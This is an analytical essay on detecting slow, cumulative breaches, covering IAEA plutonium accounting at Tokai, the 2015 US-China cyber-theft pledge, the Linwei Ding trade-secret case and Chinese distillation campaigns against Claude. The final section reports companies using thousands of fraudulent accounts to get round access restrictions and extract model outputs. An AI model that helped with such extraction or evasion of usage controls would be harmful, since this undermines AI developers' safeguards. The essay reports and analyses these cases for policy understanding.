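Governments shouldn't wait until the probabilities are high before paying attention to small breaches. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, described how someone can defeat a commitment through "salami tactics", breaking it in steps too small to be worth a fight. His example in *Arms and Influence* (1966) was a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and is soon swimming, but his parents can't point to the step that broke the rule.

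If a country is probing like this, its first breach matters however little harm it does. If the other side says nothing, the country learns that it can go further, and its next breach will look like a small change from what the other side has already accepted. It is also easier for a government to stop early, before it has spent a lot of money or staked its prestige on continuing. Dewey complained that the negotiators of the 1970s had dismissed violations as irrelevant whenever the gain was small, and on this point he was right.

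Schelling's argument doesn't show that any particular country is probing. Most small breaches may be mistakes, and a government that treats every mistake as a challenge will ruin agreements worth keeping. The order of events can help distinguish probing from mistakes. A country that is testing limits will tend to go further when nobody objects, and may come back with a slightly different breach after a complaint. A careless country's mistakes shouldn't depend much on whether anyone noticed the last one.

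A government can also ask a question before it makes an accusation. The Mershon Center paper argued that American officials needed hardly more than a sense of unease to raise a matter with the Soviet Union. O'Neill's rule explains why. If an unnecessary question does a tenth as much harm as a missed violation, it is worth asking whenever the probability of cheating is above about 9 percent. Six charges from one shared source would justify a question even from someone who initially put that probability at only 5 percent. They would fall far short of justifying an accusation if a wrong one could destroy the treaty.

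The reply then becomes new evidence, and it may be better than anything on the original list. An honest government can often offer records or a visit that a cheat would want to refuse. But questions are less effective if the other side learns that a bad answer has no consequences. Baker's addition in 1992 covered only detection. Ifft considered the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification, and Koch and colleagues recommended that governments decide in advance which violations are likely and how they would respond.

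## 1994–2003: missing plutonium in Japan and the sum of small losses

Baker asked for inspections that could detect patterns of small violations, but he gave no rule for adding the violations up. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, already had such a rule for plutonium. Its inspectors visit factories that handle plutonium as powder or liquid, where a thief could take a little every month, each time less than the measurement error.

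### How inspectors keep the books

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear weapon, allowing for manufacturing losses. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms.

The IAEA calls it an abrupt diversion when a government removes this much in a single action, and a protracted diversion when it removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) gives the agency's deadlines for detecting the loss of plutonium ready for use in a weapon as one month after an abrupt diversion and one year after the start of a protracted one.

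Inspectors look for both by comparing a plant's books with its stock:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

A plant that starts the month with 100 kilograms of material, receives 50 and ships 60 should have 90 left. If it finds 89.2, 0.8 kilograms are unaccounted for, though not necessarily stolen. Scales are imperfect and powder sticks in pipes, so at a plant that handles loose material, the measured amount almost always differs from the books and is sometimes higher.

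A thief can take material, record the remaining stock honestly, and have this difference attributed to measurement error. The IAEA therefore estimates the standard deviation of the difference, which is the typical size of the measurement error, and investigates if the difference is more than two or three standard deviations from zero. If nothing has been stolen, the difference will still exceed two standard deviations about 5 percent of the time and three about 0.3 percent of the time.

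The IAEA's definition of protracted diversion covers only the period between two stocktakings, usually a year. Someone who stole 7 kilograms a year would never meet it. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese campaign group, made this point in *Data* about plutonium at Tokai, a village northeast of Tokyo, where losses below the threshold in each year might exceed it over several years. The agency also keeps a running total across periods and looks for trends in it.

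### A theft of 0.67 kilograms a month

Suppose a plant takes stock every month, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 kilogram. Someone steals 0.67 kilograms a month, or 8 kilograms a year. If inspectors raise the alarm whenever more than 2 kilograms seem to be missing, they have about a 9 percent chance of noticing the theft in any month.

The thefts are easier to detect in the running total because they all push it in the same direction, while random errors partly cancel. After *n* months the thief has 0.67*n* kilograms, but the standard deviation of the accumulated error is only √*n* kilograms.

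| Months | Stolen (kg) | Standard deviation of the total (kg) | Stolen amount in standard deviations | Effect of a steady 0.3 kg bias (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 24 | 16.0 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 7.2 |

After twelve months, the stolen 8 kilograms amount to about 2.3 standard deviations. Inspectors who test the year's total against a limit of two standard deviations have a 62 percent chance of detecting the theft and a 2 percent chance of a false alarm at an honest plant. Twelve separate monthly tests would have a 68 percent chance of detecting the theft, but a 24 percent chance of at least one false alarm at an honest plant.

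The example treats each month's error as independent, which makes running totals look a little less accurate than they are. One month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock. If the plant overstates it, too little plutonium seems to be missing in the first month and too much in the second, and the two errors cancel in the total.

A 62 percent chance is still well short of what the IAEA's outside advisers recommended, which was at least a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection, with false alarms below 5 percent. To reach 95 percent, the loss has to be about 3.3 standard deviations. In this example that takes just over two years, by which time the thief has enough plutonium for two bombs.

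Steady errors are harder to deal with than random ones. Suppose the plant's instruments are slightly off, like the eastern village's dock scale, so that 0.3 kilograms seem to vanish every month. After a year this bias has added 3.6 kilograms to the apparent loss, nearly half a significant quantity. Taking more measurements doesn't help, because the bias accumulates as steadily as a theft. After about 45 months it would exceed two standard deviations by itself, and the inspectors would have what looked like good evidence of a loss that never happened. A bias in the other direction would hide a real theft. Inspectors can estimate a bias by measuring samples of known size and correct for it, but some of it usually remains.

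Including other kinds of evidence can improve a running total. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) tested this on simulated data from a uranium enrichment plant. During about one shipment in five, the plant secretly made 1 kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, using slightly more power so that its deliveries hardly slowed. It would have needed 28 of these batches for a significant quantity. Of the four methods tested, only a running total that combined two kinds of data detected the diversion without a long delay. Real plants are less predictable than simulated ones, as the IAEA's experience at Tokai showed.

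### The dust in the glove boxes

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium powder. Technicians handled the powder inside sealed chambers called glove boxes. Soon after the plant opened in October 1988, engineers and IAEA inspectors noticed that plutonium was building up inside the glove boxes.

The designers had expected about 1.5 kilograms of plutonium to stick in each of the 17 boxes, or roughly 25 kilograms in total. By 1994 three of the boxes held about 43 kilograms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*, and the total was about 70 kilograms.

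The company that ran the plant had worked with Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, on an instrument to measure the dust without opening the boxes. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, put the instrument's overall uncertainty at about 15 percent, partly because of bias. In 1990, when the boxes contained about 20 kilograms of plutonium, that was about 3 kilograms. When they contained 69 kilograms, it was about 10, which is more than a significant quantity, so the instrument's errors could hide enough plutonium for a bomb.

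The IAEA wanted the company to cut the boxes open and measure the plutonium directly, and the company resisted. The dispute stayed private until May 9, 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, published a letter asking the American government to seek the plant's closure. A spokesman for the Japanese Foreign Ministry insisted that the plutonium was not missing.

Even Jinzaburo Takagi, a physicist and leading critic of Japan's nuclear program, thought this was probably true. But he pointed out that other countries might suspect a diversion if the IAEA couldn't locate the material. In Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), he asked why Japan could "get away with this" when North Korea was under attack over smaller amounts. Yukiya Amano, a Foreign Ministry official who later became head of the IAEA, replied that Japan's plants were being inspected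 and North Korea's weren't, and that Japan had told the agency everything.

Amano's answer is persuasive about intent, because a government planning to steal plutonium would be unlikely to help inspectors build an instrument to find it. But Japanese officials admitted that they had not voluntarily told the public about the problem, which made an ordinary engineering failure look worse when it came out.

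The company then agreed to close the plant, recover the dust and replace the old glove boxes, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996, more than two years after the disclosure and about eight years after the first signs of trouble, it announced that less than 10 kilograms remained unaccounted for. Recovering the plutonium provided much better evidence than another estimate would have, but Kuperman and colleagues point out that the remainder was still not below one significant quantity.

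It also left out the plutonium in scrap at Tokai, a possibly larger problem. Press reports estimated that the scrap held another 100 to 150 kilograms, much of it too impure to measure well. A 10 percent error on 150 kilograms is 15 kilograms, and for the dirtiest scrap the error could reach 50 percent. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year program to make the scrap uniform enough to measure.

### The 206 kilograms that never arrived

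An older plant at Tokai extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the plant had produced 206 kilograms less than expected since it opened in 1977, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The shortfall was about 25 significant quantities, or nearly 3 percent of all the plutonium that should have gone through the plant. Over 25 years, it averages about 0.7 kilograms a month, almost exactly the rate of the invented theft.

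But nobody had weighed the 206 kilograms. According to a government paper for the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, the power companies had used a computer model to calculate how much plutonium their spent fuel contained, and the reprocessing plant compared this figure with what it measured after dissolving the fuel. Any plutonium that existed only in the model, or that left the process before reaching the measuring tank, would therefore appear to be missing.

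The missing plutonium took years to explain. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA had inspected the plant since 1977 but did not agree with Japan on random sampling of the liquid waste until 1996. By 1998 the samples had shown that the operator's figures for the waste were wrong. The IAEA, the government and the operator then worked on better measurements while the plant was shut down. In January 2003 the agency said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

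In April the government published a final breakdown, which the IAEA endorsed. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) gives the figures.

| Where the plutonium went | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Into high-level liquid waste | 106 |
| Lost through radioactive decay | 29 |
| Stuck to discarded fuel tubes | 12 |
| Still unaccounted for | 59 |
| Total | 206 |

Much of the plutonium in the waste had been in sludge that workers washed off filters. The sludge went to the waste tanks by a separate route that bypassed the measuring tank. Some plutonium was also lost to decay. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, so fuel that waits five years for reprocessing loses about a fifth of its plutonium-241. For the fuel tubes, the operator and Los Alamos had developed a detector that counted neutrons from the plutonium stuck to them.

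Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste and on used tubes is hard to measure. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figures, but it doesn't make the explanations wrong. The plant did have routes around its measuring tank, and the agency had found the error in the waste figures by taking its own samples.

The last 59 kilograms are still more than seven significant quantities. The ministry blamed the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium a reactor produces. The amount is about 0.8 percent of the plant's total, within the uncertainty of about 1 percent that the IAEA expects when a reprocessing plant balances its books. That is less reassuring over 25 years, because random errors should mostly have canceled. A gap that lasts so long suggests a steady bias. A flawed computer model could produce one, but a slow theft would leave the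 same gap. Nobody could distinguish between the two from the books alone, so the case against theft also depended on cameras, seals and inspections.

### Larger plants and slower alarms

Running totals work less well at larger plants because the errors grow with the amount of material. Japan designed its newer reprocessing plant, at Rokkasho, to handle about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project there, calculated that an uncertainty of 1 percent would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. At a plant of this size, a loss would have to reach about 246 kilograms for inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it, with a 5 percent rate of false alarms.

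In 1990 Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed checking the plutonium accounts every week, so that less plutonium passed through between checks. But a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, so the plant would have to estimate what was inside its equipment while it was running, and these estimates have their own errors.

Inspectors could also lower the threshold for raising an alarm. Lyman argued in 2005 that people had accepted more false alarms at airports after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and should accept more at plutonium plants too. In 2014 he and his coauthors acknowledged that operators who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore them or even switch the system off. Investigating an alarm can also be expensive; properly checking one discrepancy at Tokai had cost $100 million.

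Accounting has sometimes found a real loss. In 2005 a pipe at the Thorp reprocessing plant in northwest England leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Several safety instruments were broken, and the staff who kept the plutonium accounts were the first to notice the loss. They saw that less material was arriving at the measuring tank than they expected from the records. By then the leak was about eight months old, far beyond the one-month goal for detecting an abrupt loss.

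To keep a running total of losses, inspectors need a declared starting stock, repeated measurements, and a common unit for adding up the losses. The reprocessing plant at Tokai started from a calculated stock, and the fuel plant had trouble measuring the material in its glove boxes. Both could add up losses in kilograms, because a kilogram of plutonium is equally useful whenever it is stolen. The IAEA can also add up losses of different materials by counting significant quantities, treating 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as equivalent to 8 kilograms of plutonium. Reagan's officials had no common unit for adding a badly announced military exercise to a radar, and AI companies have no such unit for the knowledge they lose.

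## 2015–2026: the pledge against commercial theft, and AI knowledge carried by employees

The Soviet Union had signed the treaty that its radar violated, but when know-how passes from an American AI company to China, it is often unclear whether anyone has broken a promise. The closest thing to a relevant agreement between the United States and China dates from September 2015, about three months before OpenAI was founded.

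During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, he and Barack Obama announced a no-theft pledge, meaning a state's promise not to steal, or help others steal, foreign commercial technology. Obama called it a "common understanding", and the two governments never made it a treaty. Under its main clause, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (Conventus Law, 2015).

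An act violates the pledge only if it meets four conditions: it is a theft, it uses computers, a government commits or knowingly supports it, and its purpose is to help businesses compete.

Under these conditions, a company that steals from a competitor without its government's knowledge does not violate the pledge, and neither does a spy who walks out with a paper blueprint. The pledge also does not cover military hacking, which both governments wanted to continue, or distillation by a private company. Obama said only that the United States did not engage in cyber economic espionage "for commercial gain".

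The condition about purpose creates the same difficulty as the ABM Treaty's exemption for space-tracking radars. Suppose Chinese military hackers copy the design of an American AI chip. The pledge allows this if they want to understand American weapons and forbids it if they mean to give the design to a Chinese chipmaker. The stolen files are identical in either case, and the victim may learn the purpose only years later, when a similar chip goes on sale.

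The pledge also did not provide for inspections. According to the text reproduced in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, both governments promised to answer requests for information about malicious hacking and to cooperate with investigations. They also set up a high-level dialogue that would meet twice a year, as often as the Standing Consultative Commission was required to meet. The commission could discuss whether a radar was legal, but the dialogue's stated purpose was to review how promptly and how well each side answered the other's requests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

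### Did the hacking stop?

The best early evidence came from FireEye, an American security company that tracked 72 hacker groups it suspected of working from China. It recorded more than 70 intrusions by such groups in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

The pledge can't explain most of that fall. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the decline from mid-2014, more than a year before Xi's visit. It discusses possible causes including Xi's reorganization of the Chinese military, embarrassing publicity about Chinese hacking in 2013, and American indictments and sanctions. SecurityWeek noted an even sharper drop just before the two presidents met, when Washington was reportedly preparing economic sanctions. American pressure may have produced both the pledge and part of the decline.

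FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the decline may reflect hackers becoming more careful. "We're not saying that this is necessarily China's packing up and going home," said Will Glass, a FireEye analyst. Thirteen of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

In 2018 the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, concluded that the Chinese government was still carrying out and supporting thefts from American companies' computer networks. China rejected the charge. The Trump administration used the finding to help justify tariffs on Chinese goods, so the office that made it was arguing for a penalty, though that doesn't make the finding wrong.

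FireEye and the Trade Representative could both have been right. A handful of intrusions is a great improvement on 70, but even one violates the pledge if a government carried it out to help a company. The number of intrusions is also a poor measure of how much the hackers took, since one that copies a chip design can be worth more than 50 that copy sales brochures.

The Trade Representative's finding is stronger evidence that some theft continued than that Xi made the pledge in bad faith. Xi might have intended all along only to reduce the most visible hacking, or he might have meant to keep the promise and then stopped caring about it as relations with Washington got worse. Outside observers would have seen much the same behavior in either case.

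As of December 2026, the United States and China appear to have no public agreement specifically on the theft of AI technology. A trade agreement signed in January 2020 required China to strengthen its laws against trade secret theft, including theft by hacking or breach of confidentiality. But outlawing theft by companies and individuals is not the same as pledging that the state itself will not steal. In October 2026, the United States relied on one of its own sanctions laws to punish several Chinese organizations over stolen Google files.

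### What an employee may take to a new job

Employees can also take knowledge out of a company, and American law treats this very differently depending on what they take and for whom.

Engineers are generally free to take their skill and experience to a competitor. California, where many leading AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most contracts that forbid it. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a judge put conditions on someone's new job only on evidence of a threatened theft, not "merely on the information the person knows".

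Employees who leave still owe their former employer confidentiality. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of a former engineer, Google's employment agreement requires staff to hold confidential information "in strict confidence", to keep no copies when they leave, and to avoid outside work that competes with Google. An employee can violate the last of these terms without stealing anything, for example by advising a competitor on weekends. That violation is a matter between the employee and Google, but taking trade secrets to benefit someone else can also be a crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years.

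Theft for a foreign state is a more serious crime, economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors have to prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body connected to one. Such bodies include any entity a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

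An employee's skill is hardest to distinguish from an employer's secrets when nobody has copied a file. Suppose an engineer spends six months learning that a promising way of training a model doesn't work. The engineer can hardly help avoiding it at the next company, which may save the new employer a lot of computing power. This algorithmic insight might qualify as a trade secret, because the law protects secrets that exist only in someone's memory. But without a file transfer as evidence, the old employer would struggle to prove that the engineer had used it.

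### Why hiring figures cannot show theft

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled some of the best American ones. In a study that year for the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of about 200 researchers who had written DeepSeek's papers to find out where they had trained. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had been affiliated with an American institution at some point.

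These figures are mild evidence against the idea that DeepSeek depended on people who had learned their methods in America, but they aren't evidence either way about theft. An affiliation might mean a year at a university whose researchers publish nearly everything they find, and one person with the right files could matter more than 50 colleagues with American degrees.

More detailed hiring data would have the same weakness. Suppose 1,000 engineers move between AI companies in a year. The data show 1,000 moves whether ten of them take secret files or none do. Since the figure is equally probable either way, its likelihood ratio is 1, and it should not change anyone's estimate of how much theft there was.

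An unusual pattern of hiring can be slightly more informative. If a company hires eight people from one small team in a month and soon releases a product like the one they were building, their old employer has reason to check its logs for copied files. But the new company may simply have wanted a team that already worked well together, so any evidence of theft would have to come from the logs.

The knowledge that employees carry through lawful job moves can still add up. If 40 engineers each bring a competitor one useful insight, the competitor may gain more than it would from a stolen folder. As in the eastern village, the effect is cumulative and nobody has acted in bad faith. The old employer would have no lawbreaker to accuse, but it could pay people more to stay or tell each of them less.

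### xAI's suit against OpenAI

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that Li had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company was hiring xAI employees to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this.

The second suit required evidence about OpenAI as well as the people it had hired. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint, though she allowed xAI to revise it. She concluded that xAI had described possible misconduct by its former employees but had not alleged enough facts to show that OpenAI encouraged them to take secrets or used what they took. She was ruling on xAI's allegations, before any trial of the facts.

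In an earlier dispute, stronger evidence led to a settlement and a conviction. Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car program with confidential files, and Uber later bought the company he had founded. Waymo, the Google sister company that took over the program, sued Uber and settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one of 33 criminal counts. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in jail and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump later pardoned him.

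Both disputes were between American companies. If the recipient had been Chinese, politicians might have called the same conduct a national security threat, but the evidence that the recipient was involved would have been no stronger.

### How Linwei Ding took Google's files

The best-documented loss of AI secrets to China involved Linwei Ding, who joined Google in 2019. He worked on software for the data centers where Google trains and runs large AI models. According to the indictment, he periodically uploaded confidential files to a personal account from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023.

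Google had software to flag suspicious transfers. Ding got around it by copying text from internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading those.

Prosecutors' count of the files he took grew during the case. The first indictment, in March 2024, mentioned more than 500 files, and the second more than 1,000. Prosecutors eventually put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict gives a lower figure of more than 2,000 pages. This presumably covers only the material central to the trial, since The Wire China reports that prosecutors alleged the theft of 105 separate secrets.

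The files described Google's specialized AI chips, the software that lets thousands of them work together, and a custom network card. The charges did not concern an AI model's weights. A competitor with these files would have learned a lot about how to build and run an AI supercomputer, but would still have had to make or buy the chips.

Less than a month after Ding began the uploads, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, wrote to him about a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, and was running it while still working for Google. He did not tell Google about either company. That November he sent colleagues a document about Google's computing platform that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

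Google caught Ding only after he uploaded more files, to a second account, on December 2, 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. On December 8 he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, without mentioning the earlier files. He was in China that week, and another employee had been scanning his badge at the office so that he would seem to be in California. On December 14 he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.

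On December 29 Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the first of which was 19 months old.

This was a series of small removals, like a protracted diversion of plutonium, and averaged about 25 documents a week. But the inspectors at Tokai couldn't measure the plutonium accurately enough to know whether any was missing, whereas Google had a record of the transfers and hadn't recognized what they were. A company with such records can find a slow theft by adding up what each employee has sent out, but it can't tell from the number of pages how much they would help a competitor.

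### Theft, but not espionage

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction on AI-related espionage charges.

On the espionage charges, prosecutors had to prove only that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body connected to it. They did not have to prove that China had recruited him. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled in 2025 that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft and that the thief need not have handed anything over, Courthouse News reported.

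Their evidence came mostly from late 2023. Ding had quoted Chinese government policy to investors, and an internal memo showed that Zhisuan hoped to sell to state agencies and universities. He had also applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, writing that his product would help China match the international level of computing infrastructure.

Timing became the central problem. Chhabria considered the theft complete by April 2023. At a hearing in June 2026, he told prosecutors he found it "very hard" to infer Ding's intent that April from what Ding did in September or October. They replied that Ding had been following one plan since 2022. They also pointed out that he had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, by which time he was seeking government support. But Chhabria thought they had never presented the download to the jury as a separate theft.

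On August 20, 2026, he overturned the seven espionage convictions and let the seven for theft stand. In a passage quoted by MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that the trial had produced no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. He found that by late 2023 Ding had, at most, developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government."

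This ruling depended partly on how prosecutors had argued their case, so it doesn't prove that Ding never wanted to help the Chinese state. But nobody showed that the state had asked for the files, paid for them or received them. Ding's repeated deception of Google is strong evidence that he acted in bad faith, but almost no evidence that China did.

On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding has appealed his conviction.

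The sentence was shorter than the 18 months Levandowski received in a case with no foreign recipient, but longer than the eight months Peter Kisang Kim received. Kim had taken secrets from the chip company Broadcom and referred to them at a Chinese start-up (Department of Justice, *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*). Chhabria had called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

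The State Department took the matter more seriously and, on October 19, 2026, imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up program that had accepted Zhisuan and invested in it. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of the five entities' shares or debt. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act requires such penalties for foreigners who engage in or benefit from "significant theft" of American trade secrets. The government had first used the act that February, against a Russian broker and two companies. Beijing objected strongly, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

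Judge Chhabria and the State Department did not necessarily contradict each other, because a clumsy thief can take valuable things. They also applied different standards, since Chhabria had to consider what Ding did and intended, while the State Department had to decide whether the theft was significant. A company cannot tell from either standard how many stolen pages would make a theft significant.

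China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage two months after Chhabria had thrown out those convictions. Anyone who compiles a list of Chinese thefts from such reports will count an overturned finding against the Chinese state.

### Which losses would violate the pledge?

The economic espionage law covers a thief who means to help a government, even if that government knows nothing about the theft, while the 2015 pledge covers a government that means to help companies. So even if Chhabria had upheld every count against Ding, the verdict would not have shown that China broke its pledge.

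The table compares the cases with three invented ones, the last three rows.

| What happened | Illegal under American law? | A violation of the 2015 pledge? |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher with American experience joins DeepSeek, bringing only general skill | No | No, because nobody stole anything |
| An xAI engineer allegedly takes files to OpenAI | Yes, if the allegation is true | No, because no government took part |
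| Kim uses Broadcom's secrets at a Chinese start-up | Yes | Not without evidence of government support |
| Ding copies Google's files and founds Zhisuan | Yes, as trade secret theft | Not on the evidence at his trial |
| Chinese state hackers copy a model's weights for a Chinese company | Yes | Yes |
| The same hackers copy the same weights for military use only | Yes | No |
| A Chinese official pays an employee to upload training code for a Chinese company | Yes | Probably, if an upload by an insider counts as "cyber-enabled" |

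None of the real cases in the table is a proven violation by China, and adding them together doesn't change this. A hundred thefts like Ding's might add up to a large gain for Chinese companies, and American prosecutors could charge each thief. But without government support, the thefts would not break the pledge, because it is a promise about what governments do.

Thefts by employees could also become evidence about the government, because the pledge forbids it to "knowingly support" theft, and what a government knows can change. If the United States sent Beijing evidence that a start-up was founded on stolen files, and a Chinese ministry then gave the start-up a grant, that grant would be much harder to explain as an honest mistake than one given before the message. China also promised timely responses to requests about malicious cyber activity. If an insider's uploads counted as such activity,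 American officials could complain about a refusal to answer without proving who had ordered the theft.

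## 2024–2026: distillation campaigns against American AI models

American companies and agencies say that Chinese AI developers have been distilling American models since at least late 2024. To do this, a developer only needs accounts to collect a model's answers, whereas Linwei Ding needed a job at Google to take its files.

The public complaints began in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, when OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting outputs. Google reported a smaller case that month, involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

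In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and about 150,000, or less than 1 percent of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

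Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests, and information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its best evidence of purpose was that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might also switch to a new model, but rarely so fast or on such a scale.

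In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported his concern that these campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The State Department then sent a cable naming the same three companies that Anthropic had named, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

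On June 10 Anthropic wrote to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee about Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and technology group that makes the Qwen models. In the letter, Anthropic reported over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). This was the first time Anthropic had named a major Chinese conglomerate as the source of such a campaign, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

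In September Anthropic accused seven companies of running distillation campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives figures for five of them, and the daily averages in the table are calculated from those figures.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
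| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai, also called Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic gave no count for the other two, MiniMax and SenseTime.

The periods covered by the June letter and the September report overlap by 36 days, so adding the letter's 28.8 million exchanges to the report's 151 million would count some of them twice. At the average rate in the letter, about 23 million exchanges would appear in both totals. That leaves about 128 million for the 56 days from June 6 to the end of July, or 2.3 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Alibaba may have stepped up its campaign after the letter, or Anthropic may have become better at recognizing Alibaba's traffic.

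The exchanges also weren't all training data. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if they came from Moonshot's Kimi or a DeepSeek model. Moonshot saved at least some of these answers for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help with its AI research. The totals therefore measure unauthorized use of Claude, and distillation accounts for a large but unknown part of it.

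Outsiders have to take these counts largely on trust, since Anthropic holds the records and decides which accounts belong to which company. It competes with the companies it accused and has asked the government to penalize them. But Anthropic gave up revenue by banning the accounts, which suggests that it believed its own findings.

### Twenty-six exchanges a day

According to the June letter, 25,000 Alibaba accounts had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude over 45 days. That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account, or about 26 a day. A programmer using Claude to fix a stubborn bug could easily have that many in a morning.

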